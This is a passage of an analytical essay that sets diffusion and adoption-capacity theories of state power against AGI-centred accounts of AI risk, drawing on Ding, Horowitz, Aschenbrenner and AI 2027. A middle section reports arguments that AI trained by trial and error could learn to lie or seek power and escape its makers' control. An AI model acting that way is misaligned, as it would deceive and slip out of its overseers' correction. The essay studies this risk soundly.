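# Technology Diffusion and Military Adoption Theories as Alternatives to AGI-Centred Accounts of AI Risk

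## Two accounts of how AI changes the balance of power

Diffusion theory and adoption-capacity theory are two explanations from international security studies of how new technologies shift power between states. Both hold that a country grows stronger as its firms or armed forces learn to use a technology widely, which often takes decades, and that who invented the technology matters much less. Two political scientists developed them: Jeffrey Ding developed diffusion theory to explain economic power, and Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain military power. They and others who share their views have since used these ideas to argue against a popular view of artificial intelligence (AI), the AGI-centred account. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. On the AGI-centred account, the decisive strategic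 event is the building of AGI, or of systems beyond it, and the first state to build them may gain a lead that no rival can close.

The disagreement reached a wide policy audience in September 2025, when the magazine Foreign Affairs published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025). The article argued that the pursuit of AGI was causing the United States to lose the real AI race, which it described as a long contest over practical use. The pursuit of AGI had supporters in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body, had called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race", which does not use the term AGI but compares the contest to the space race. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, criticises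 that comparison for implying a finish line. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, another critic, says this picture leads to a policy of going as fast as possible and denying China as many chips as possible, on the assumption that whoever crosses the line first keeps the advantage for good.

The two camps overlap. Horowitz and Kahn did not want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and Horowitz also co-edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers, with Jim Mitre and colleagues. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, moved partly away from the AGI-centred account. He co-wrote one of its main statements in March 2025, but a few months later he and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that the United States should stop obsessing over AGI. The newsletter essay *The twilight of tech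 unilateralism* discusses their article.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The petrol engine illustrates the adoption theorists' terms. Invention means making the first working version, as the German engineer Nicolaus Otto did in 1876. Innovation means turning an invention into something that people can produce, sell and rely on. Engineers spent decades improving Otto's engine, and the Ford Motor Company in the United States worked out how to build cars in quantity. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into use within a country's economy or armed forces, as happened when motor vehicles became common. The adoption lag is the time between the first practical version and wide use. International diffusion is the spread of a technology from one country to another. Horowitz and Kahn use the engine to argue that the inventor's country does not necessarily capture the gains. Ford dominated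 the early car market through its production methods, and companies around the world eventually profited.

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy, can be continually improved and depend heavily on complementary changes. Electricity, the usual example, was of little use to a household without a grid, wiring and appliances. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to follow a similar course. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang accept that AI is general-purpose but think the comparison with electricity hides the danger. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies.

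The word "diffusion" has two other meanings in writing about AI, both unrelated to these theories. Diffusion models are AI systems that generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. The "AI diffusion rule" was an export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips and models could go.

### The AGI-centred account, step by step

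*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), is the fullest statement of the AGI-centred account. It runs from trends in computing to world politics. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar sequence as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote a strategy paper for governments that expect such developments.

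The sequence starts with growing capability. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Together they make AI training about ten times more effective every year. He adds a gain that is harder to measure, from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. By his comparison, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student in 2023, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

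Then AI begins to speed up AI research. Definitions of AGI vary widely, as Lindsay (2025) complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, but this matters less here because the trigger is much narrower than general intelligence. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner needs only a system that can do the job of an AI researcher, who reads the literature, thinks of an experiment, writes the code, interprets the result and repeats the process, all on a computer. He estimates that the chips in use by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, compared with the few hundred people a leading company employs, and that these systems could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task.

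Aschenbrenner estimates that a millionfold increase in research labour would speed up progress by about ten times. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He calls this the most important bottleneck. He also accepts the standard economic point that automating 70 per cent of a job soon leaves the other 30 per cent as the constraint, and he allows a couple of extra years for it. Much of his account depends on the tenfold figure, which is a judgement backed by conversations with colleagues at AI companies about how much computing power better-planned experiments would save.

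AI's acceleration of research matters so much because it can let one developer pull ahead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival when its AI starts to speed up its research. If the work goes 50 per cent faster, the company makes nine months' worth of progress before its rival reaches the same starting point, and the gap widens a little. If the work goes ten times faster, it makes five years' worth. *AI 2027* includes both cases. In its account of early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it could without AI, while its American rivals are three to nine months behind and the leading Chinese company is about six months behind. By mid-2027, OpenBrain's progress is ten times faster than it would be without AI, and a rival that was only months behind would find it very hard to catch up through its own research.

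A rival could still catch up by theft, however, because a trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it gains most of the lead at once. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese spies could infiltrate American AI companies almost at will, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe OpenBrain's security as too weak to stop a determined state. Even for the account's proponents, then, this step depends on the leader keeping its secrets, which they doubt it can do.

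Last, the company's lead becomes its country's. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take part in an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and in *AI 2027* China nationalises its AI research. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a state could use superintelligence for military research and make a century of progress in under a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give a state as large an advantage, and might even let it destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could fire.

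The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the coalition fought with weapons already in service and crews who knew how to use them. The war therefore shows the value of a technological advantage after adoption. Much of Aschenbrenner's own scenario also depends on diffusion, since someone must first build and field the robot factories, millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He expects automation to make this quick.

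Aschenbrenner has a second version that mostly avoids the problem. He raises the possibility that, if progress is fast enough, a lead of months might suffice, and the first superintelligent systems might be decisive "even before being broadly deployed", for example by hacking an opponent's military into paralysis. This version conflicts most directly with the adoption theories, because it leaves almost nothing for a country to adopt. The earlier steps also depend little on wide adoption. Aschenbrenner says AI could transform AI research while the rest of society has yet to work out how to use it and daily life goes on as before. In *AI 2027*, the first AI agents struggle to find widespread use among the public while specialised ones are already changing the work of programmers and researchers. Both accounts therefore predict that most businesses will be slow to take up AI, at least in the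 early years.

Hendrycks and colleagues share the worry about a decisive lead but expect rivals to interfere before anyone secures it. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which even nuclear weapons no longer protect those adversaries. A monopoly might come from sensors that reveal every submarine, or from effective missile defence. They argue that a rival could not tolerate that outcome and would sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or by striking the data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They also write that success in adopting AI will help determine national strength, which is consistent with Horowitz and Kahn's account.

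### Winning the race and keeping control

These accounts combine two claims, one about which state wins and another about whether anyone, including the winner, can still direct the AI it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues present both on their first pages, arguing that a state that hurries and loses control of its AI endangers every country, while a state that controls a very capable AI threatens the survival of its peers. Kokotajlo's team separates the two claims through the endings of *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe its outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team's later plan for slowing development keeps the distinction. Axios, in its *First look* (2026), lists losing control of AI and the concentration of AI power among the separate problems the team hopes to ease.

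Aschenbrenner discusses control in a separate chapter, *Superalignment*, which barely mentions China. Developers currently steer their models largely by having people rate the output and then training the models to produce what the raters approve of. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. But no rater could tell whether a million lines of code in a programming language that an AI had just invented contained a hidden security flaw, so the ratings would no longer be a reliable basis for training. A system trained by trial and error to make money might then learn to lie or seek power because those strategies succeed. Aschenbrenner says that nobody has solved this problem yet, but he thinks it is solvable. He also thinks that misaligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended, is probably not the biggest risk from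 AI.

Either claim could be true without the other. A government might win the race with systems it controls and use them to dominate everyone else. Alternatively, two governments might stay level throughout and both lose control of their systems. Even a good argument that no state can gain a lasting lead from AGI therefore answers only the claim about winning, and extending it to the claim about control would require further argument.

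The claims do affect each other, because haste can reduce the time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous point to check its systems, while a country two months ahead would press on. He does not say so, but this implies that if governments came to believe no lead was decisive, they would have less reason to hurry, and developers might get more time for safety work. Supervising a system cleverer than its supervisors would still be just as difficult.

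Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions, for instance to pursue goals of their own that they acquired in training, and people can no longer correct, restrain or shut them down. In military settings, it is easy to confuse this with more familiar failures. A drone swarm that breaks its rules of engagement because of a software fault or a commander's order is a malfunctioning or misused weapon, and people can still ground it and deal with the fault or the commander.

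It is an open question how the adoption theories bear on that fear. They may rebut it, because if AI becomes powerful only as institutions slowly build it into their work, people should meet its failures while they are small and have years to fix them. Or the theories may not address it, because they explain which countries benefit from a technology and assume that its users keep control of it. A system that escaped control inside the company that made it would not have needed wide adoption. A third possibility is that the theories describe how the fear could come true. Aschenbrenner expects armed forces to put AI into critical systems within a few years and to drop their promises to keep a human in the loop, because any force that held back would be defenceless against those that did not. If he is right about that pressure, successful adoption would lead people to hand over control that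 they later want back.

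## How the spread of general-purpose technologies shifts economic power

Ding built his theory on an idea economists developed to explain why a few inventions raise output across a whole economy. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called these inventions general-purpose technologies in a 1995 article. Their definition included wide use, continual improvement and "innovational complementarity", which means that the technology makes invention in other industries more productive. Small electric motors did this when engineers began to design refrigerators and power tools around them.

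Innovational complementarity can also hold a technology back. A motor manufacturer gains when its customers redesign their machines, and the customers gain when motors improve, but neither side collects the full benefit its spending brings to the other. Both therefore tend to spend too little, and each may wait for the other to invest first.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of the resulting delay. American firms had been buying computers for years by then, and economists were puzzled that productivity had hardly risen. David compared the computer with electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts running through the building, and each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. When factory owners first took up electricity, many of them replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts,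 which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building new factories, and few owners wanted to scrap old ones that still made money. David dated the main gains in American manufacturing to the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened.

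Ding uses the same example in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Jordan Schneider. He says that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to have the effect people expected.

### Ding's theory and leading-sector theory

Economists used the idea to explain growth in general, and Ding uses it to explain why one country's economy overtakes another's. He worked out the argument in his 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, and published it in 2024 as an article and then a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He uses "great power" to mean a country whose economy is both large and efficient. He concentrates on economic power because a country can convert it into military strength or diplomatic influence. He concentrates on productivity because it sustains growth after a country has used up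 other advantages, such as a young workforce moving from farms to cities.

Ding argues mainly against leading-sector theory, the view that states rise by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. He explained the theory to The Wire China by imagining a country as a firm that has just invented a smartphone. For a few years it sells the phone to the whole world without competition and reinvests the profits at home. Then other countries learn to make their own phones, and the profits shrink. On this view, a country's power depends on how many of these short monopolies it can win.

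Leading-sector theorists expect the largest effect soon after the invention, while the monopoly lasts, whereas Ding expects the effect to build up over decades because most of the gain has to wait for complementary changes. Leading-sector theorists also think a country gains its advantage in the innovation phase of technological change. Ding accepts this for some products, such as new medicines, where much depends on which firm is first, but he thinks it is wrong for general-purpose technologies. His reason is that no country can monopolize all the innovations in something as broad as electricity, so rivals differ mainly in how widely they use it.

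Leading-sector theory predicts that a few industries will account for most of a rising country's productivity growth, whereas Ding's theory predicts growth across many industries, including those that only buy the technology. The theories also have different implications for institutions. A government that believes in leading sectors will pay for advanced research, train the most gifted scientists and try to stop discoveries from leaking abroad, but Ding thinks a government should pay more attention to the average engineer.

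Jeffrey Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education and training systems that produce engineers who can work with a general-purpose technology. Such a technology usually needs a new engineering discipline, as the computer needed computer science. Once universities and colleges teach the discipline, thousands of people can learn in a standard form what only a few pioneers knew before. The graduates take jobs in industries far from the technology's makers and adapt it to local needs. They also carry information between makers and users, so firms that use the technology learn what it can now do, and its makers learn what users still lack. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that these institutions help makers and users coordinate, as well as filling jobs. This is his answer to the coordination problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg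 described.

The book gives the example of Yuan Wenkai, who runs a warehouse for the Chinese logistics company 4PX. Yuan went to an ordinary vocational school and became an expert in managing automation. He will probably never invent a new kind of AI, but Ding thinks a country with many people like Yuan is better placed than a country with a few famous researchers.

Ding told The Wire China that income, common technical standards and competition between firms, as well as skills, affect how fast a technology spreads. Schneider's co-host, Teddy Collins, suggested adding willingness to spend money on rebuilding workplaces, which was the obstacle in David's factories. Ding agreed that this was a separate factor, but said he preferred factors that apply across industries and that the strength of vested interests was hard to measure. His emphasis on engineers therefore partly reflects what researchers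 can measure.

### A late starter can overtake an early one

An invented example shows how much the speed of adoption can matter. Suppose a technology raises a country's output by 40 per cent once every possible user has adopted it, and by a proportionate amount before then. Country A starts in year 0, and the share of its possible users who have adopted the technology by year t follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−0.15(t − 30))). Country B starts five years later but has more engineers who can install the technology, so it follows the steeper curve 1/(1 + exp(−0.25(t − 25))). The figures 0.15 and 0.25 set the speed of adoption. Country A reaches half of its possible users in year 30, and Country B does so in year 25.

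| Year | Adoption in A | Adoption in B | Gain in A's output | Gain in B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 17.5 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 32.1% | 50.0% | 12.8% | 20.0% |
| 35 | 67.9% | 92.4% | 27.2% | 37.0% |
| 50 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 38.1% | 39.9% |

In year 10, A has twice B's level of adoption, but its advantage is worth only one percentage point of output because hardly anyone in either country uses the technology. B draws level at year 17.5. If the two economies were the same size at the start, B's is nearly 8 per cent larger by year 35. The gap then narrows as A catches up, to less than two points by year 50. B's advantage lasts only if something else sustains it, such as further improvements in the technology that A is slow to use, or B spending the extra income from its years ahead on other sources of strength.

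With these numbers, the example supports Ding's theory because B's faster adoption outweighs A's short head start. If A had reached half of its users in year 20 instead of year 30, B would not have caught up until year 32.5. By then both countries would have been at 87 per cent adoption, and B's later lead would never have exceeded about one point of output. The example also leaves out A's export profits, which are central to leading-sector theory, and assumes that being first does nothing to speed up A's own adoption. Historical evidence is needed to show whether real countries resemble the example.

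### Three industrial revolutions

Leading-sector theorists credit Britain's rise between 1780 and 1840 largely to cotton. British inventors produced the spinning jenny and the water frame, cotton production surged, and British merchants sold the cloth around the world. If cotton profits had driven the country's growth, the whole economy should have sped up soon afterwards, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book, reports that this took decades. Another review, Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), cites Ding's evidence that textiles also account for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity, industrial production and income per person.

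Ding attributes Britain's economic rise to cheap iron, which let manufacturers build machines for many trades, and to the gradual spread of mechanisation and the factory system. He argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because its mechanics and machinists had more technical knowledge on average. Some of them learnt it at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures. In his account, the people who could put machines to use mattered more than inventors such as James Watt.

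The British case does not clearly separate the theories, because Ding's thesis considers iron and steam power both as possible leading sectors and as possible general-purpose technologies. Someone could accept his emphasis on iron and still call it a leading sector. His argument therefore depends on the pattern of growth, which came late and across many industries.

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States replaced Britain as the leading economic power. Leading-sector theorists focus on the new industries of the time, such as steel, electricity, chemicals and motor vehicles, and usually explain Germany's challenge to Britain by the strength of the German chemical industry. But American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in these industries, according to a count that Chang Che of the New Yorker took from Ding's book.

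Ding argues that Americans were better at spreading a method of production. Improved machine tools could cut metal and wood so precisely that a part would fit any copy of a product. If part of a rifle broke, its owner could replace just that part. Manufacturers used the same method for sewing machines, bicycles and much else, and it became known as the American system of manufactures. Ding links its spread to practical courses in mechanical engineering, many of them at the land-grant universities, which the government had supported across the country and outside the elite institutions. He also thinks that American engineers had closer ties with entrepreneurs and leading research centres.

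Chemicals provide the most direct comparison, because Germany had the better scientists and the larger export industry. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen summarise Ding's finding that Germany led in discovery, while the United States gained the strategic advantage by applying basic chemical processes in many industries. Victor Seow, a historian, adds that Germany's breakthroughs and strong scientific education did not make it the leader in overall productivity. This is good evidence that a country can dominate a new science-based industry without becoming the leading economy, but weaker evidence that such dominance is worth little. In *Research*, an annotated list of his work, Ding says that both America and Germany overtook Britain in this period, and chemicals may have helped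 Germany do so.

Electricity explains little of America's rise in this period. According to David, factories got most of the gain from electricity after 1914, when the United States had already passed Britain. Wellisz also notes that American industry electrified decades after the generator was invented in 1871. Ding's explanation therefore relies on machine tools, an older technology that had had time to spread.

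In the third case, Japan never overtook the United States, although leading-sector theory implied that it would. By the 1980s Japanese companies had taken large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned that Japan would eventually turn its economic strength into military power, and a poll late in the decade found that more Americans feared Japan than the Soviet Union. Japan's total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, had reached about 90 per cent of the American level before it stalled in the 1990s.

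Ding found that Japan's productivity grew about as fast as America's in industries that produced information technology, but lagged far behind in industries that used it heavily. Japanese firms were making excellent electronic goods while much of the country's economy was slow to computerise. Ding blames this on a shortage of software engineers. Japan built centres of excellence at a few universities, but its centralised system was slow to spread computer science courses to others. American universities changed their courses more easily and drew on a large number of immigrants.

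The Japanese comparison is stronger evidence than the British and American cases, because a general national slump would not by itself explain why the two groups of industries diverged. But it does not show that a lack of engineers caused the whole slowdown, and Ding told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part. American firms such as Microsoft and Intel led important parts of the computer industry in the 1990s, so a leading-sector theorist could also cite the American recovery as support.

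### Computers in other countries, and China

Ding's book adds a statistical chapter that examines whether, across a larger group of countries, those with better training in software engineering also computerised more. Wei and Solingen consider this a useful complement to the historical cases, which trace how the process worked in a few countries, because the statistics can indicate whether it holds more generally. The chapter covers only the first half of the theory, the link from skills to adoption. Most countries in a broad sample were never candidates to become the world's leading economy, so the claim that wide adoption changes which power leads still depends on the three historical cases.

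Ding also applied the theory to China in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity, and averaged each country's world rankings within each group. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and research spending by its top three firms, while diffusion capacity included the strength of links between universities and businesses.

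| | Average rank on innovation | Average rank on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China was thus almost level with the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. Other figures in the testimony also showed China behind on diffusion. It ranked 83rd in a 2017 index of access to and use of information and communications technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2020 and 2021 it had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding acknowledged that China had spread high-speed rail and mobile payments very quickly. He thinks these are exceptions, because the government can order railways to be built and consumers can take up a cheap app on their own, while a general-purpose technology spreads only if a great many separate businesses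 adopt it.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), the journal article behind the testimony, compares China with the Soviet Union, as does Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024). The Soviet Union trained huge numbers of scientists and beat the Americans into space, but its planned economy was bad at moving new methods from the laboratory into ordinary factories. American analysts who counted scientists and research spending overestimated the Soviet Union. Ding believes analysts of China are repeating the mistake, and he told the commission that America's lead in science and technology should endure.

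Ding's numbers are suggestive but rough. An average of rankings does not show how far apart countries are, and another researcher might sort the indicators differently. Ding told The Wire China that richer countries adopt technology faster partly because their firms have more to spend, and China was much poorer per person than the United States. Some of China's deficit in adopting technology may therefore disappear as it grows richer, even if its institutions do not change. The data also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they describe China's position before the current period of AI development.

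### The reviewers' objections

David Kang, one of the roundtable's reviewers, doubts that Japan was a fair test of the theory. He argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had, by his figures, about a third as many people. Each Japanese person would have had to produce about three times as much as each American for Japan to equal America's output. China has about four times America's population and could match American output with a quarter of America's income per person. Kang also attributes Japan's later stagnation more to a complacent political culture and a failure to carry out economic reforms than to slow computerisation.

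Ding replies that population is the wrong measure, because a great power needs both size and efficiency. He puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and says that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent. Those two percentages cannot rest on the same measure of prices, because a country with half as many people and 85 per cent of the income per person would produce about 43 per cent as much. The 71 per cent figure probably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. On a measure that allows for prices in each country, Japan was much further from overtaking the United States than Ding's reply implies, so Kang's argument is stronger here. But Kang's point about population does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, or why it lagged mainly in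 the industries that used computers.

Kang also argues that China may well catch up with the United States, citing a figure from Ding's own book that gains in total factor productivity accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. He infers that China might have more potential to innovate and grow than other countries, though he says he does not know whether this counts for or against Ding's theory. Ding answers that China remains well behind the United States in productivity, further behind than it is in total output. But a country can be far behind in productivity and still be catching up quickly.

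Objections like Kang's are hard to settle with so few cases. Ding chose the three industrial revolutions that historians commonly recognise, including one in which the leader did not change. Wei and Solingen praise him for including that case, since a researcher who looked only at successful challengers would learn little about what separates them from unsuccessful ones. But each case has its own wars, policies and populations, and three cases are too few to rule out all of these as causes.

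Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, agrees with Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, although the Foundation for American Innovation quotes an earlier statement of Drezner's as a summary of the leading-sector view. But he thinks a measurement problem makes Ding's theory useful only in hindsight. Unless people can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, a government cannot know which one to spread, and renewable energy might turn out to have wider uses than AI.

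Ding accepts that forecasting is difficult but thinks early signs exist. Researchers can count how many fields of technology appear in the patents that mention an invention, or how many industries advertise jobs that require knowledge of it. AI scores higher on such measures than biotechnology or blockchain. He also suggests comparing two technologies to see which one changes the other. AI is changing electric vehicles, for example by predicting when they will need maintenance, while electric vehicles are doing little to change AI. These tests can identify a technology with many possible uses, but not how long those uses will take to produce results. That makes it hard to answer Drezner's further complaint that few politicians have much incentive to make the decisive choices if the results are decades away. Ding replies that governments can at least avoid doing harm, for instance by continuing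 to admit the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

Wei and Solingen ask how anyone can tell a good training system from a bad one before the technology has spread. If the only evidence for good training is that diffusion followed, the theory explains nothing. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact form such a system should take, since it changed from evening lectures in one century to computer science degrees in another. He says its function of broadening engineering knowledge and making it systematic stayed the same. That is a fair answer for the past, where he can count courses and engineers separately from the machines in use, but it is less help to a government deciding what training AI will require. Seow adds that adoption is hard to observe. An official may record a system as installed when workers hardly use it or cannot keep it running, and states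 have reasons to exaggerate their success.

Leadership at the frontier and skill at diffusion may also be difficult to separate. Ding acknowledged in his testimony that the country that pioneers a method has an advantage in adopting it, partly because some of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and stays with the people who developed it. The two capacities go together in most countries, so a comparison can distinguish between the theories only in countries that have one capacity without the other. Ding's main examples are America before 1914 and Japan in the 1980s. He also cites an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, which suggests that a country can do well with other people's inventions. But that knowledge was able to cross borders, so the estimate is weak evidence about a technology that its owner manages to keep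 secret.

Ding also told the commission that the theory is limited to a rising power's ability to keep growing faster than its rivals. He said analysts may be right to prioritize innovation when they study prestige, control of supply chains or military power. He added that an armed force can be the first to field a new system and still fail to spread it through its units, a subject he has examined with Allan Dafoe.

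Wei and Solingen end with questions for further research, including whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its spread. Ding's reply does not address this question, although his mechanism assumes that people supply the skills. If an AI system could do the work of the engineer who fits it into a warehouse or a bank, a shortage of engineers would delay adoption much less. Owners might still have to rebuild their workplaces, as they did for electricity.

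## What determines whether armed forces can use a new technology

Armed forces often own a new technology for years before they learn to fight with it, much as factory owners bought electric motors long before they rearranged their machines. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and its officers wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could act as a mobile airfield and attack the enemy by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses this example to introduce the theory he now applies to AI, which he had published in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

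### Money and organisation

In Horowitz's theory, a state can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and its armed forces can change their recruiting, training or operations to suit. Together, the money and the ability to change make up the state's adoption capacity.

According to a critical *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, the book defines a major military innovation as a major change in how leading armed forces fight. The innovation in the naval example is therefore carrier warfare, and the ship is only part of it. The book counts time from the "demonstration point", when someone first shows what the innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states may then try to copy or counter the innovation, look for allies, or stay neutral.

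Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources needed to adopt a technology. Horowitz judges it mainly by the cost of each unit, and he rates a technology as less demanding if civilians also use it.

Organisational capital is harder to measure. Horowitz borrows the idea from business, where analysts subtract the value of a firm's buildings and machines from its stock market value and treat the remainder as the worth of its organisation. Armed forces have no share price, so he uses three substitutes. He reads internal documents to see how broadly a force defines its main task, because a force with a broad purpose has less to give up. The US Marines, for example, define their task more broadly than the US Army. He uses budgets to see how much a force spends on experiments. He also counts the years since the country last changed its regime or lost a major war, on the view that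 older organisations are more rigid.

A state adopts an innovation successfully if it has more money and more organisational capital than the innovation requires. A rich state may therefore fail because its navy is rigid, as may a poorer, more flexible state that lacks the funds. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, sets out the resulting predictions in his 2024 lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*.

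| | Low financial intensity | High financial intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low organisational demands** | Fast spread, short first-mover advantage, small or brief effect on power (chemical weapons) | Medium spread, fairly short first-mover advantage, tends to strengthen existing powers (nuclear weapons) |
| **High organisational demands** | Medium spread, fairly long first-mover advantage, threatens existing powers (blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism) | Slow spread, fairly long first-mover advantage, large and lasting disruption (carrier warfare) |

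High costs favour rich countries because few others can pay. The need for organisational change often puts those countries at a disadvantage, because a force that dominates with its present methods has many senior people whose careers depend on those methods. A first mover gains power for as long as it alone has the innovation. Later adopters face lower barriers because they can avoid the first mover's expensive mistakes. Lin-Greenberg notes that this can give them an edge over the pioneers once they catch up.

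### Carriers, bombs and battleships

Carrier warfare is the best case for the organisational half of the theory. According to Horowitz's 2018 article, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and China worked on it for two decades before its navy started to become competent. A crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a moving ship while working with the rest of the fleet, and a government cannot buy that skill. But the result depends partly on what Horowitz counts as success. The Yale Review of International Studies complains that he seems to count only a very large carrier with a full group of escorts. France's *Charles de Gaulle* is smaller but launches jets by catapult, as the American carriers do. If France counts as a partial success, adoption is a matter of degree, and a theory that sorts states into adopters and non-adopters misses much of what happened.

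Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation, so Horowitz's theory predicts that rich states will get them and grow stronger. North Korea doesn't fit this prediction well, because it built them with one of the world's poorest economies. A government that wants a weapon badly enough can spend a much larger share of its income on it. South Korea gave up a nuclear programme after the United States promised to protect it. The theory concerns what states are able to do and leaves out what they want, which matters a great deal in the nuclear case.

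Horowitz's case study of battlefleets covers the all-big-gun steel battleship, which Britain introduced with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. He rates both its cost and its organisational demands as medium. Navies had to pay for larger ships and learn to direct heavy guns at long range, but their officers did not have to rethink what a battleship was for. Germany and the United States had similar ships in service by 1910. This fits the theory, but medium ratings produce such moderate predictions that many other outcomes would have fitted too.

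### The dispute over suicide terrorism

*Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) studies suicide terrorism, which provided many more cases than Horowitz could find among states. He treats it as an innovation that nearly any armed group can afford but many find hard to adopt, because it changes whom they recruit and what they train recruits to do. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were all leading groups before suicide attacks spread in the 1980s, and none adopted them in the short or medium term. Al Qaeda had no record of running its own operations and so no settled habits. It also had money and committed members, but Osama bin Laden sent people to learn from Hezbollah before the 1998 attacks on US embassies in East Africa. Horowitz concludes that some of the necessary knowledge passes only through direct contact.

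In his data on 233 groups, 41 of which had adopted the method, younger groups seemed more likely to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and found that it did not support the theory.

Their most damaging criticism is of how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year therefore counted as 23 years old, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted a year counted as one year old, though neither had time to become bureaucratic. The measure depends only on when a group began, and 18 of the 41 adopters began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks and the war that followed may have produced groups that already wanted to use the method.

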